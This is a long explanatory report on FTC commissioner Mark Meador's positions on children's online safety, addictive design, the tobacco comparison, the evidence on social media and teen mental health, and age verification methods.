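# Mark Meador on children's online safety, addictive design and Big Tech accountability

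## Who is Mark Meador, and what can an FTC commissioner do about Big Tech?

Mark R. Meador is an American antitrust lawyer and a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Since taking office in April 2025, he has argued that technology companies knowingly design products that harm children, that age checks should support parents, and that AI chatbots must be subject to the same consumer protection law as any other product. Much of his argument concerns addictive design, meaning features such as infinite scroll and autoplay that he says keep people using a service longer than they want. His ability to act on these concerns depends on a few legal powers, some of them weaker than they look, and on a Commission with five seats, only two of them filled for most of 2026.

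Meador studied philosophy at the University of Chicago and law at the University of Houston. He began his career in the FTC's Bureau of Competition, according to his FTC biography, and later worked as a trial attorney in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and as deputy chief counsel for antitrust to Sen. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican. Before joining the Commission he was in private practice and a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Senate confirmed him 50 to 46 along party lines, according to *Mark Meador Confirmed as Newest Republican FTC Commissioner* (McDowell and Gorecki, 2025), and he took the oath on April 16, 2025. His earlier work was almost all in antitrust. Consumer protection, the side of the FTC on which his case about children mostly rests, "wasn't my main specialty going in", he said in *Consumer Protection and Public Trust* (2025),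 a September speech to the advertising industry's self-regulatory body.

In the same speech, he said that people acting in good faith can reach opposite conclusions in antitrust cases. Consumer protection cases often leave him outraged, and he feels their moral force "a great deal more". He was also speaking as a father of six with a seventh on the way. His outrage is clearly sincere, but the FTC can't rely on it in court.

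### The powers

The FTC's main legal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which separately bans "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress passed the competition ban in 1914 and deliberately left it undefined so that the agency could work out its meaning case by case. Congress added the consumer protection ban in 1938 in equally broad words, and the tests for applying them came later.

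Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they choose or do. When a company aims a message at children, the FTC asks how an ordinary child in that audience would understand it. The test for unfairness has been in the Act itself since 1994. The FTC must prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

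Deception is usually the easier claim to bring against a social media app, because the FTC can compare what a company told parents with what it knew or did, and need not show that a particular child was harmed. An unfairness case against infinite scroll is much harder. The FTC would have to show that the feed itself causes substantial injury, that teenagers and their parents could not reasonably avoid it (by closing the app, say, or switching on parental controls), and that the injury outweighs the feed's benefits to users. Congress also barred the agency from basing an unfairness finding mainly on public policy. Meador would therefore have to turn his moral argument into one based on evidence of injury before he could use it under Section 5.

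Congress has also passed narrower statutes for the FTC to enforce. The most important here is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires parental consent before online services collect data from children under 13. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle allegations under it. According to the FTC, Disney had mislabeled videos on its YouTube channels and so collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meador told the advertisers that month that the data then helped Disney target advertising at those children. COPPA suits a case like this well because it sets a clear duty and a financial penalty for breaching it. But it covers only the data of children under 13, so a feed that keeps a 15-year-old up until three in the morning doesn't violate it. Meador called the protection of children's data "just the tip of the iceberg".

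The FTC can also order companies to answer questions about their business without accusing them of anything. These inquiries are called 6(b) studies, after the section of the Act that authorizes them, and the Commission opened one into the makers of AI chatbots in September 2025. Studies carry no penalties and can be slow. At a Senate hearing on April 15, 2026, Sen. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked when the FTC would finish a 6(b) study of personalized pricing, a year after it had released early summaries. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied that he didn't know, according to the transcript in *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* (Lima-Strong, 2026). Meador still rates the tool highly. In a speech covered in *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan* (Keith, 2026), he credited FTC investigations and studies between 1918 and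 1998 with helping to bring about at least 15 acts of Congress, including COPPA. If he is right, studies matter mainly because they lead to legislation, which may take years.

### Winning without getting the money back

The largest gap in these powers is in getting money back for consumers. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency go straight to federal court for a permanent injunction, an order to stop. For some four decades the FTC also used it to make companies return what they had taken, on the theory that a court that could issue an injunction could also order refunds. In 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that theory because Congress had authorized an injunction, which governs a company's future conduct.

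The FTC still has two other routes to refunds. The first is available when a company has broken a specific rule or a statute that provides its own monetary remedies. Ferguson said at the April hearing that he cannot seek redress for consumers over a violation of Section 5 alone, but "with a rule I could". The second requires the FTC to win an administrative case and a final cease-and-desist order, and then prove to a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Cantwell warned that this route would also close if the FTC stopped bringing Section 5 claims before its own administrative judge.

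No FTC rule forbids infinite scroll or autoplay, two examples of addictive design. If the agency sued a platform over them under Section 5 alone and won, the platform would have to change its product but could keep everything it had earned in the meantime.

Meador thinks the Supreme Court read the statute correctly, and he has repeatedly asked Congress to change it. His example at the hearing was Aylo, the company behind Pornhub. The FTC and the state of Utah had charged it with misconduct involving the distribution of child sexual abuse material and of sexual material posted without consent. They won what Meador called strong injunctive relief, but they could not get compensation for the victims, which he put at millions of dollars. He told the senators that the case was not an outlier, that billions of dollars stay with wrongdoers, and that the gap in the law influences which investigations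 the FTC takes on.

The amount of money at stake is less clear than he made it sound. Cantwell said that the FTC returned more than $11 billion to consumers between 2016 and 2020, but only $2 billion since the ruling. Ferguson claimed more than $3.2 billion for the past year alone. These last two figures conflict if they count the same thing, and nobody at the hearing reconciled them. Ferguson's total suggests that the remaining routes can still produce large sums where they apply.

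After the hearing, Cantwell reintroduced S. 4311, a bill to restore the power, according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), a law firm's summary. Meador has been vague about how far the restored power should reach. *FTC Commissioner Mark Meador Highlights Consumer Protection Priorities at NAD Con*, from the advertising lawyers' network GALA, reported that he offered no specifics on its scope when he first made the appeal in 2025. The omission matters because companies could obviously fight over how many years back refunds should go and whether they should cover honest mistakes.

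### Suing companies without running them

Meador wants an FTC that sues readily and otherwise leaves companies to manage themselves. In his confirmation hearing statement, *Statement of Mark R. Meador*, he promised that the law would be enforced "vigorously and fairly" and warned against spending resources on pet projects that risk making bad law. A year later, he argued in *Antitrust for Digital Markets* (2026) that enforcement exists to stop abuses of economic power, not to engineer the economy. For AI and other new technology, he recommended "neither heavy-handed regulation nor reflexive deference to scale". He applies the same approach to children. Marx reported in *Meador sees FTC as strong enforcer but not overly prescriptive* (2026) that he wants the agency to enforce privacy law strongly, especially for the young, but that it has no plans to tell companies how to run their businesses.

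Meador blames much of what went wrong on regulators' belief in the 2000s and early 2010s that technology moved too fast for them and that they should keep out of its way. Several companies built up immense economic power during that time, he told the Washington Examiner in *FTC commissioner says populist shift among Republicans is here to stay* (2025). His remedy is competition, and he said the free market does not function without it. When people have real alternatives, they can leave a product they dislike, so the company has to offer something better or lose them.

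This works less well for children than for most customers. Meador said in *America First Antitrust* (2026) that market exchange deserves moral respect only when the choices in it are free and informed, and he doesn't think children can make informed judgments about the advertising they see. More rivals might even make things worse. If companies earn money by holding attention, a new competitor has an incentive to build a stickier feed. Meador partly concedes the point in *Antitrust for Digital Markets*, where he describes deceptive practices setting off a "race to the bottom" in which firms cut quality and protections to keep up. Competition can plausibly give parents a safer app to choose, but their children may not want to use it. This is presumably why he relies on consumer protection law, and on parents having the final say, when he discusses children.

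His preference for cases over rules also has drawbacks. He likes cases because they can target specific offenders. In *America First Antitrust* he praised Ferguson for dropping the previous administration's general ban on noncompete clauses and pursuing individual abusers, such as a pet cremation company that had imposed them on nearly 1,800 employees, including hourly laborers. But an order binds only the company it names, and other companies have to guess how it might apply to them. Because of the gap in Section 13(b), a rule is also one of the few ways the FTC could recover money over addictive design. Ferguson told the senators, in a discussion of direct selling, that rulemaking may have to be "part of the discussion" if Section 5 proves too weak without refunds. However, Duball's *FTC Commissioner Meador stresses agency preference for 'case-by-case' enforcement* reports that the agency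 plans no prescriptive rules on digital issues. Meador therefore depends on Congress both for refunds and for any general duty on platforms. He seems comfortable with Congress imposing such a duty, since the Washington Examiner lists him as a supporter of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require platforms to prevent and mitigate certain harms to children. He seems to object to agencies writing broad rules for themselves rather than to regulation in general.

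Free-market critics doubt that the FTC keeps enforcing separate from managing in practice. Sen. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the April hearing, complained that the FTC pushes companies into decades-long settlements whose terms "read more like legislation". Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in *"Without Unduly Burdening Business" Returns to FTC Mission* (2026) that the agency's current leaders pursue ideological goals that have little connection to its mission, even though they profess to leave honest businesses alone.

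### One vote, and a president who can remove it

A commissioner's speech has no legal force, so Meador created no new duties for companies when he compared social media to tobacco at an FTC workshop in June 2025. The Commission acts by majority vote, and the chairman directs the staff. By April 2026 only Ferguson and Meador were left. President Trump had fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, and the third Republican, Melissa Holyoak, had left for a federal law enforcement job. Both remaining members must agree before the Commission can act, which gives Meador's vote unusual weight. He has mostly voted with Ferguson, and the FTC's list of his recent statements includes several that he signed with Ferguson or in which he joined him.

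The firings also led to a Supreme Court ruling that a president can dismiss any FTC commissioner at will. The FTC Act had allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a limit the Court upheld in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Slaughter sued and won in two lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. The Court overruled the 1935 decision and struck down the limit, as the law firm Venable explained in *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). Meador had told the senators in April that he would accept dismissal by a future Democratic president.

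He welcomed the new arrangement in a speech on September 14, 2026, saying that "independent" had become "an excuse for incompetence". According to Keith, he argued that the FTC had spent too much effort defending its independence and too little developing Section 5, because its leaders preferred cases they were likely to win. He singled out Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden, for putting her own ambitions ahead of its mission. He wants the FTC to answer to the president, to bring harder Section 5 cases that would give businesses and courts clearer rules, and to make more use of its power to study industries. The speech was about competition, so it is weak evidence that he plans to sue over children's apps. But a commissioner who thinks his agency has been too cautious in choosing cases is more likely to vote for a difficult one.

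Accountability to the president can hinder enforcement as well as help it. Cantwell objected at the April hearing that Congress had wanted members of both parties, on staggered terms, so that the agency would serve the public and not the president's allies or donors. Ferguson testified that the White House had not asked him to take up or drop any case, though he had discussed policy questions with its advisers. Even if that remains true, greater presidential control makes enforcement more responsive to a change of administration, as attorneys at the law firm Wiley observed in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*. A campaign against addictive design would probably take years of litigation, and the next president could end it by replacing the people running it.

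Meador may soon have a new colleague. Trump's first choice for Holyoak's seat, David MacNeil, who runs a car mat company, waited months for confirmation before his nomination was dropped in November 2026. Trump then nominated Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection and oversees its work on children's privacy. Progressive critics object that he once ran a Houston business that lent to used-car buyers with poor credit at high interest, as Dayen reported in *Former Subprime Auto Lender Tapped for FTC* (2026). Mufarrige's Senate hearing was set for December 1, with the administration hurrying to confirm its nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Godoy's *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (2026). If the Senate confirms him, the Commission will have three Republicans, the most the law allows from one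 party, and no Democrats. Meador would then no longer be able to block the chairman on his own.

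## Why does Meador compare social media to tobacco, and does the evidence support him?

Meador made his fullest case against social media on June 4, 2025, in the closing speech of an FTC workshop called "The Attention Economy: How Big Tech Firms Exploit Children and Hurt Families". The attention economy is the business of making money by holding users' attention, usually to show them ads. He argued that companies in this business hook children, reassure parents and hide what they know, as cigarette makers did. His evidence about the companies' conduct is fairly strong, at least for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. But he has much weaker evidence that social media caused a rise in mental illness than there is against cigarettes.

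### The workshop

The FTC (2024) first announced the event in September 2024, under the Biden administration, with the subtitle "Monopolizing Kids' Time Online". It was to be a virtual session the following February. The speakers, including industry professionals, were to discuss the scientific research and the effects, "both positive and negative", of design features on young people. The agency postponed the session and rescheduled it with the new subtitle and new speakers.

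The agenda in the FTC's *The Attention Economy Workshop* (2025) lists all three Republican commissioners and two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Katie Britt. Most of the panelists came from conservative or family advocacy groups, such as the Heritage Foundation and the American Principles Project, though a Georgetown technology scholar also spoke. The agenda includes no social media company and no session on the research. In his opening speech, Ferguson asked Congress for more parental control, including a right to see children's messages and erase their accounts, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *FTC Outlines Focus on Parental Rights at Child Online Safety Workshop*.

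David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had accepted that the original event was balanced. The FTC had invited him to that event but not to the revised one. The day before the revised event, he predicted "a one-sided airing of grievances against tech companies". He had a personal stake, but the agenda supports his prediction. An agency is free to hold an event to rally support, but this one was a poor place to find out whether the features at issue harm children.

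### The tobacco playbook

Meador opens his keynote, *The Attention Economy* (2025), with Big Tobacco's arguments against regulation, letting the audience think of social media before he names the industry. The arguments are familiar in Washington: regulation would hurt American innovation, threaten freedom and let foreign competitors get ahead. Others on his list are that parents are responsible for their own kids, that the research isn't settled, and that a government that gets involved will take more freedoms next.

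Meador also argues that tobacco companies could not assume that people would buy their products forever, so they went after the next generation with characters like Joe Camel, the cartoon mascot of Camel cigarettes. He says social media companies have the same incentive because technology moves fast and users can leave. But children need their parents' permission, so, he says, the companies advertise time limits and parental controls on Washington's billboards and bus stops. He adds that they keep damaging research to themselves and spend heavily to discredit outsiders who publish theirs.

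His evidence for these steps is uneven. He says that as a parent he welcomes the safety features, so he objects only to the motive behind the advertising. He gives no example of a social media company attacking a researcher; his one example is a 1993 tobacco industry handbook called "Bad Science". His quotation on parental responsibility comes from Nick Naylor, a fictional lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking*.

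A more basic problem is that a dishonest industry can use a sound argument. Inserra points out that politicians once blamed television, rock music and video games for corrupting the young, on evidence that never became conclusive. The makers of those products could have used most of the lines on Meador's list and would have been largely right. We can't tell from either history whether the alarm over social media is justified, because Meador picks a scare that turned out to be justified and Inserra picks several that didn't.

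Meador also left out the FTC's Joe Camel case. In 1997 the agency charged R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camels, with unfairly promoting cigarettes to children. He would probably need the same legal theory, unfairness, against addictive design. The company retired Joe Camel within weeks. The FTC dropped the case in 1999, after a settlement between the states and the industry had secured similar restrictions, so there was never a final ruling on the theory.

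### Features built to hold attention

In his September 2025 speech to the advertising industry, Meador said Silicon Valley had worked with psychologists on ways "to make sure nobody ever leaves their platforms", and he named four methods.

- Infinite scroll loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page, so there is never a natural place to stop.
- Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes. Continuing takes no decision, while stopping does.
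- Haptic feedback is the phone's small vibration. It can call a user back to an app, or make a tap or swipe feel more satisfying.
- Dark patterns are interfaces built to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. An app might make notifications easy to turn on, for example, and bury the switch that turns them off.

Such features plausibly prolong use, and there is some experimental evidence that autoplay does. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) had some of their 76 participants turn autoplay off, and those participants watched less. But watching more television than intended is very different from having a mental illness.

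Inserra mainly objects that complaints about design are really complaints about content. He argues that nobody would hold hearings about autoplay if children were bingeing on videos about the Roman Empire, and adds that good books are "page turners" too. The distinction between design and content matters legally because the First Amendment sharply limits the government's power to regulate speech based on its content.

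Meador is partly right. He criticizes both the endless feed and the content children find there, such as communities devoted to eating disorders and self-harm. But a teenager who watches videos about Roman history until three in the morning is still exhausted at school, and a night-time limit would help regardless of what was on the screen. The design argument is strongest for lost sleep and time. It is weakest for the body image and self-harm cases that give his speech most of its force, because the content causes much of that harm.

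The same distinction also comes up in the dispute over Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet platforms from most liability for what their users post. Meador argues that Congress was thinking of companies that host other people's posts. He thinks today's platforms do something different, because their algorithms choose posts and push them at users, including extreme and predatory material. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, disagree with him. They told the Supreme Court in a 2023 brief in *Gonzalez v. Google* that the law protects recommendations, which they saw as descended from the content curation of the 1990s. The Court decided that case without settling the question, and federal appeals courts have since split on it.

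Meador may still be right that the law should treat promotion differently. Section 230 has not kept design claims out of court. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal and refused to delay the trial in a case brought by several states, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026).

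### What Meta knew

The tobacco comparison depends heavily on concealment. Meador offers three pieces of evidence for it, and all three concern Meta.

The first is internal Meta research that the Wall Street Journal published in September 2021. In focus groups, interviews and surveys, teenagers told Meta's researchers that they often felt "addicted" and unable to stop. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who had already reported body image problems. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Meador repeats the slide without the qualification. The research also relied on teenagers' own judgments of how the app had affected them, which are weak evidence of cause but good evidence of what Meta had heard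 from its users.

His second example came from his own agency's antitrust suit against Meta. At the trial in May 2025, FTC lawyers introduced a 2019 internal report on accounts that Meta had identified as likely groomers, meaning adults who befriend children in order to abuse them. Bloomberg reported on May 6 that minors made up 27% of the accounts Instagram recommended to these adults, compared with 7% of those it recommended to adults generally. Meta answered that the documents were years old and out of context, and it did later restrict such recommendations. But this is the strongest of his three examples, because the figures come from the company's own systems and don't rely on anyone's memory or mood.

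The third is an allegation by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, in her 2025 memoir *Careless People*. She wrote that the company offered advertisers access to 13-to-17-year-olds when they felt "worthless" or "insecure", and that it could detect when girls deleted selfies and show them a beauty ad right then. Part of this had surfaced in 2017, when an Australian newspaper obtained a Facebook document about teenagers' moods. Facebook responded that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data. Meta has dismissed the book as a mix of old claims and false accusations. The 2017 document shows that the company analyzed teenagers' emotions with advertisers in mind. Whether it sold ads on that basis remains disputed, and Meador said "allegedly" when he cited the claim.

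A better parallel with tobacco appeared after Meador spoke, when Reuters reported in November 2025 on court filings by school districts suing Meta. According to the filings, people who gave up Facebook for a week in a 2020 Meta study reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings also say that Meta then stopped the work, and that one employee compared keeping quiet about it to what tobacco companies had done. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed. In August 2026, on the first day of a trial brought by several states, a former employee testified that Meta had downplayed internal warnings about harm to kids, FOX 10 Phoenix reported in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*.

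So the comparison of conduct holds reasonably well for Meta. But Meador applies it to the whole industry, and he cites no comparable document from TikTok, Snapchat or YouTube in his speech.

### What the statistics show

Meador took his figures on mental health from Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist whose 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for a collapse in teenagers' well-being. Meador told the workshop that major depression had risen since 2010 by 161% among boys and 145% among girls. Suicide rates among children aged 10 to 14, he said, had risen by 91% for boys and 167% for girls.

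These percentages are accurate but hard to interpret without the underlying rates. According to data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the suicide rate for girls aged 10 to 14 rose from about 0.9 per 100,000 in 2010 to about 2.4 in 2021, which is the 167% increase. This amounts to one more death a year for roughly every 67,000 girls, or around 150 more across the country. That is a terrible number of dead children, but the starting rate was low enough that a modest change in it can produce a large percentage. The rate had also gone up earlier, from about 0.5 in 1999, so the rise did not start with the smartphone.

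In his January remarks, *Age Verification Workshop* (2026), Meador applied the same 91% and 167% figures to "adolescent boys" and "adolescent girls". Most listeners would take those terms to include 16- and 17-year-olds. Older teenagers die by suicide at much higher rates than 10-to-14-year-olds, but their rates rose by a smaller percentage, so applying the figures to adolescents in general overstates the change.

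The end year also matters. Haidt's depression figures match the government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, in which the share of girls aged 12 to 17 with a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. For both sexes together, the share fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024. Meador told his January audience that depression had "surged" and did not mention the fall. Teenagers kept using social media during those years, so something else must explain at least part of the change. The pandemic is an obvious candidate for the peak.

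### Does social media cause the harm?

Meador concedes that it is hard to isolate the effects of social media or smartphones, and in January he said that "correlation isn't causation, of course". He bases his argument on timing and on social comparison as a mechanism, citing a 13-year-old girl who could not stop comparing herself with others. Yet he also told the workshop that the link to anxiety and depression is "not all that hard to figure out", just like the link between smoking and lung disease.

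That link took decades of research to establish. Smokers are about 15 to 30 times as likely to get lung cancer as nonsmokers, and research on social media has found no effect nearly that large.

Some recent studies support him. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. It compared each child with their own average, which removes fixed differences such as family background. When children used social media more than usual, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, by about 0.07 to 0.09 of a standard deviation. Depressive symptoms did not predict more social media use later, which counts against the idea that unhappy children use social media more.

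*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors* (Xiao et al., 2025) addresses Meador's concern more directly. Among 4,285 American children, those whose use of social media became increasingly compulsive were about twice as likely to show suicidal behavior as those whose compulsive use stayed low. Total screen time made no difference. This fits his view that addiction is the problem, but the study can't rule out that troubled children become compulsive users because of their troubles.

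Unlike Nagata, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other over time* that heavier social media use did not predict more anxiety or depression a year later, for boys or for girls. They followed some 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester over three school years. The two studies addressed much the same question with similar methods and children of similar ages, but reached different answers, as one would expect if the average effect is close to zero.

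Experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid thousands of randomly chosen users to stay off one platform for six weeks before the 2020 election, while a control group stayed off for one week. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 of a standard deviation, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 52nd. It seemed to come mainly from women under 25, which supports Meador a little, but the participants were all adults.

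Haidt has a serious reply to results like these. If social media harms teenagers by changing how a whole school spends its time, one person who quits alone will not recover the old social life and may feel left out. Experiments on individuals can't test that. This is still a hypothesis, though, and the evidence so far seems to fit best with a small average effect and larger harm to some vulnerable children. That could justify a good deal of regulation, but it doesn't justify attributing most of the rise in depression and suicide to the apps.

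### Verdicts and remedies

Juries have been more willing than researchers to conclude that social media causes harm. On March 24, 2026, New Mexico won a verdict against Meta, and the next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a woman, as Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The woman, a 20-year-old identified as K.G.M., won $6 million. In June, a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta has appealed.

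A jury in such a case decides whether a company's conduct probably contributed to one person's injuries. The jury can be right even if the effect on the average teenager is tiny, so the verdict is poor evidence about national trends. Thousands of similar claims are pending, and the companies have since settled most of the test cases. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks causation is among the companies' better defenses but that they don't trust juries with such a nuanced argument.

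The largest settlement came on August 26, 2026, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to end claims by 52 state and territorial attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, though many commentators called the settlement social media's "Big Tobacco" moment. In 1998, cigarette companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion.

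The settlement's terms have more to do with Meador's list of design features than with tobacco. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and can choose a feed that isn't personalized. Meta must also lock them out from midnight until 6 a.m. and hold back notifications while they are at school. The 1998 tobacco agreement mostly restricted advertising, such as billboards and sports sponsorship. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, considers the analogy poor because a platform collects data on its users and keeps changing in response, which a cigarette cannot do. Another difference favors the companies, because teenagers use these apps to talk to their friends, while no amount of smoking is good for a child. It therefore makes sense to limit the apps rather than try to eliminate them.

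Regulators may also have less freedom here than they had with cigarettes. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers worry some of Meta's concessions would not survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or court had imposed them. In addition, $5 billion of the settlement depends on the states persuading Meta's competitors to make similar commitments. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its rivals.

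All of this came from state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and their lawyers. If the FTC had sued under Section 5 alone, it could not have made Meta pay the $12 billion that the states are guaranteed.

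## Why does Meador support age verification, and how does he answer the objections?

Most rules that treat children differently online work only if a service knows which users are children. Meta, for example, can lock teenagers out of Instagram at midnight only if it knows who they are. The usual solution is age verification, a check that a user is old enough for a service. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to order Meta to verify users' ages, arguing that the company's settlement with other states shows it can comply, according to Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*.

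Meador argued for age checks at an FTC workshop on January 28, 2026. He is right that age limits are not new and that parents need some help enforcing them. But he was too confident that the technology is secure, and he dismissed a free speech objection that had already defeated a law on video games, one of his own examples.

### From the liquor store to the website

Meador began by criticizing the phrase "digital natives", the usual name for people who grew up with the internet, because it suggests that the online world simply happened to them. He prefers "digital subjects" because, in his view, powerful people have spent two decades experimenting on the young to learn what makes them anxious and what keeps them on their phones. He was also annoyed by a display at the Smithsonian's natural history museum that likened worries about smartphones to earlier alarm over writing, the telegraph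 and television. He thinks such comparisons excuse adults from protecting children.

After citing some statistics on teenagers' mental health, Meador gave examples of age limits at offline businesses. A 12-year-old can't buy cigarettes at 7-Eleven, and a 16-year-old can't buy bourbon at a liquor store. When he was growing up, GameStop wouldn't sell M-rated video games to preteens, and AMC cinemas wouldn't sell 13-year-olds tickets to R-rated films. He said he had deliberately avoided the words "age verification" up to that point because the principle behind it is decades or even centuries old. Communities have long kept some products away from children, and online checks would extend the practice.

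The analogy supports the principle of age verification but fits the practice less well. A clerk asks for ID only when a customer looks young, then glances at it and hands it back. Website operators can't see their visitors, so they have to check adults as well as children, and an online check can leave a record.

### When parents and the law disagree

Meador's best reply is to critics who say that parents should "just parent better". He calls this a bad-faith argument and points out that nobody would stop liquor stores from checking IDs on those grounds. He sees the law as a backstop that makes parents' lives easier without taking over their role. This seems right, since even an attentive parent can't supervise every phone a child might borrow. But he didn't address the good-faith version of the objection, which is that phone makers could give parents better controls, so that only families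 who wanted an age check would face one.

Meador had given parents a stronger role in his September 2025 speech to the advertising industry. He said that "permissionless innovation", a slogan for launching new technology without asking regulators first, shouldn't apply in the household, where "parents have the final say". He called people who want permissionless access to children "predators".

Meador doesn't say what happens when a parent decides that a 14-year-old is ready for Instagram but the law doesn't allow it, and his examples support different answers. A parent can take a child to an R-rated film or buy them an M-rated game, so those limits only stop children from buying on their own. But a store can't sell cigarettes to a 12-year-old, even with a parent's permission.

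State laws differ in the same way. Georgia requires social media platforms to verify the ages of all users but lets under-16s open accounts with a parent's consent, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). Florida bars children under 14 from having accounts on the platforms its law covers, even with a parent's consent. In Congress, a House subcommittee put off a social media ban for children in September 2026 and advanced a parental consent bill instead, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

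If Meador means what he says about parents having the final say, he should prefer Georgia's approach. But even a consent law puts some pressure on parents, because a child whose parent never responds can't join. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026), a student group challenging a Texas law on app stores told the Supreme Court that parents, not the government, have the right to decide how closely to watch over a child. That is a serious objection to a ban, but a much weaker one to a form that a willing parent can complete in a few minutes.

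### How the checks work, and how often they fail

Many services only ask users for their date of birth, and the FTC long accepted this. Ferguson told the agency's June 2025 workshop that the method puts up "little to no barrier", since a child can type in an earlier year. Meador praised two alternatives.

The first is third-party verification, in which a platform hires an outside company to check new users' ages. Each user shows the company an identity document or takes a selfie from which software estimates their age. The company then tells the platform whether the user is old enough, without passing on the document or photo.

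Speakers at the workshop discussed a more private version, which hides the user's identity from the site and the site's identity from the verifier. JD Supra's *Growing Up Fast* calls this a double-blind model. In one design, the verifier gives the user a digital token that proves only that its holder is over a certain age, and the user shows the token to the site.

Meador's other method is behavioral age verification, his term for working out users' ages from how they use a service. A platform might train a model on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, to identify browsing and activity patterns typical of children. The model then estimates the probability that each other account belongs to a child, and the platform decides how high that probability must be before it acts.

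| Method | What the user hands over | What the verifier learns | What the platform learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary third-party check | An ID or a selfie | The user's identity or face, and often which platform asked | Whether the user is old enough |
| Double-blind check | An ID or a selfie | The user's identity or face, but not the destination | Whether the user is old enough, but not who it is |
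| Behavioral check | Nothing extra | There is no verifier | An estimated age, based on the user's activity |

With either kind of third-party check, the user learns only whether it succeeded, and has to trust the verifier to delete the evidence.

Behavioral checks require the least from users, but on a large platform their errors affect many people. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose a platform has a million users, including 100,000 minors. Its model catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, so it misses 10,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults. A third of the people it flags are adults. If the platform then flags accounts on weaker evidence, it might catch 98% of the minors but also flag 15% of the adults. It would then miss 2,000 minors but wrongly flag 135,000 adults, more than the total number of minors on the platform.

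The accuracy of age estimates has been measured better for faces than for behavior. In a 2024 evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, the best software had an average error of about 3.1 years on visa photos, down from 4.3 years a decade earlier. That is good enough to tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. An Australian government trial in 2025 found face estimates unreliable within two or three years of an age limit.

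Independent tests of behavioral checks are scarce. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that a system built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. That result is hard to judge without knowing how many adults the system mistook for minors.

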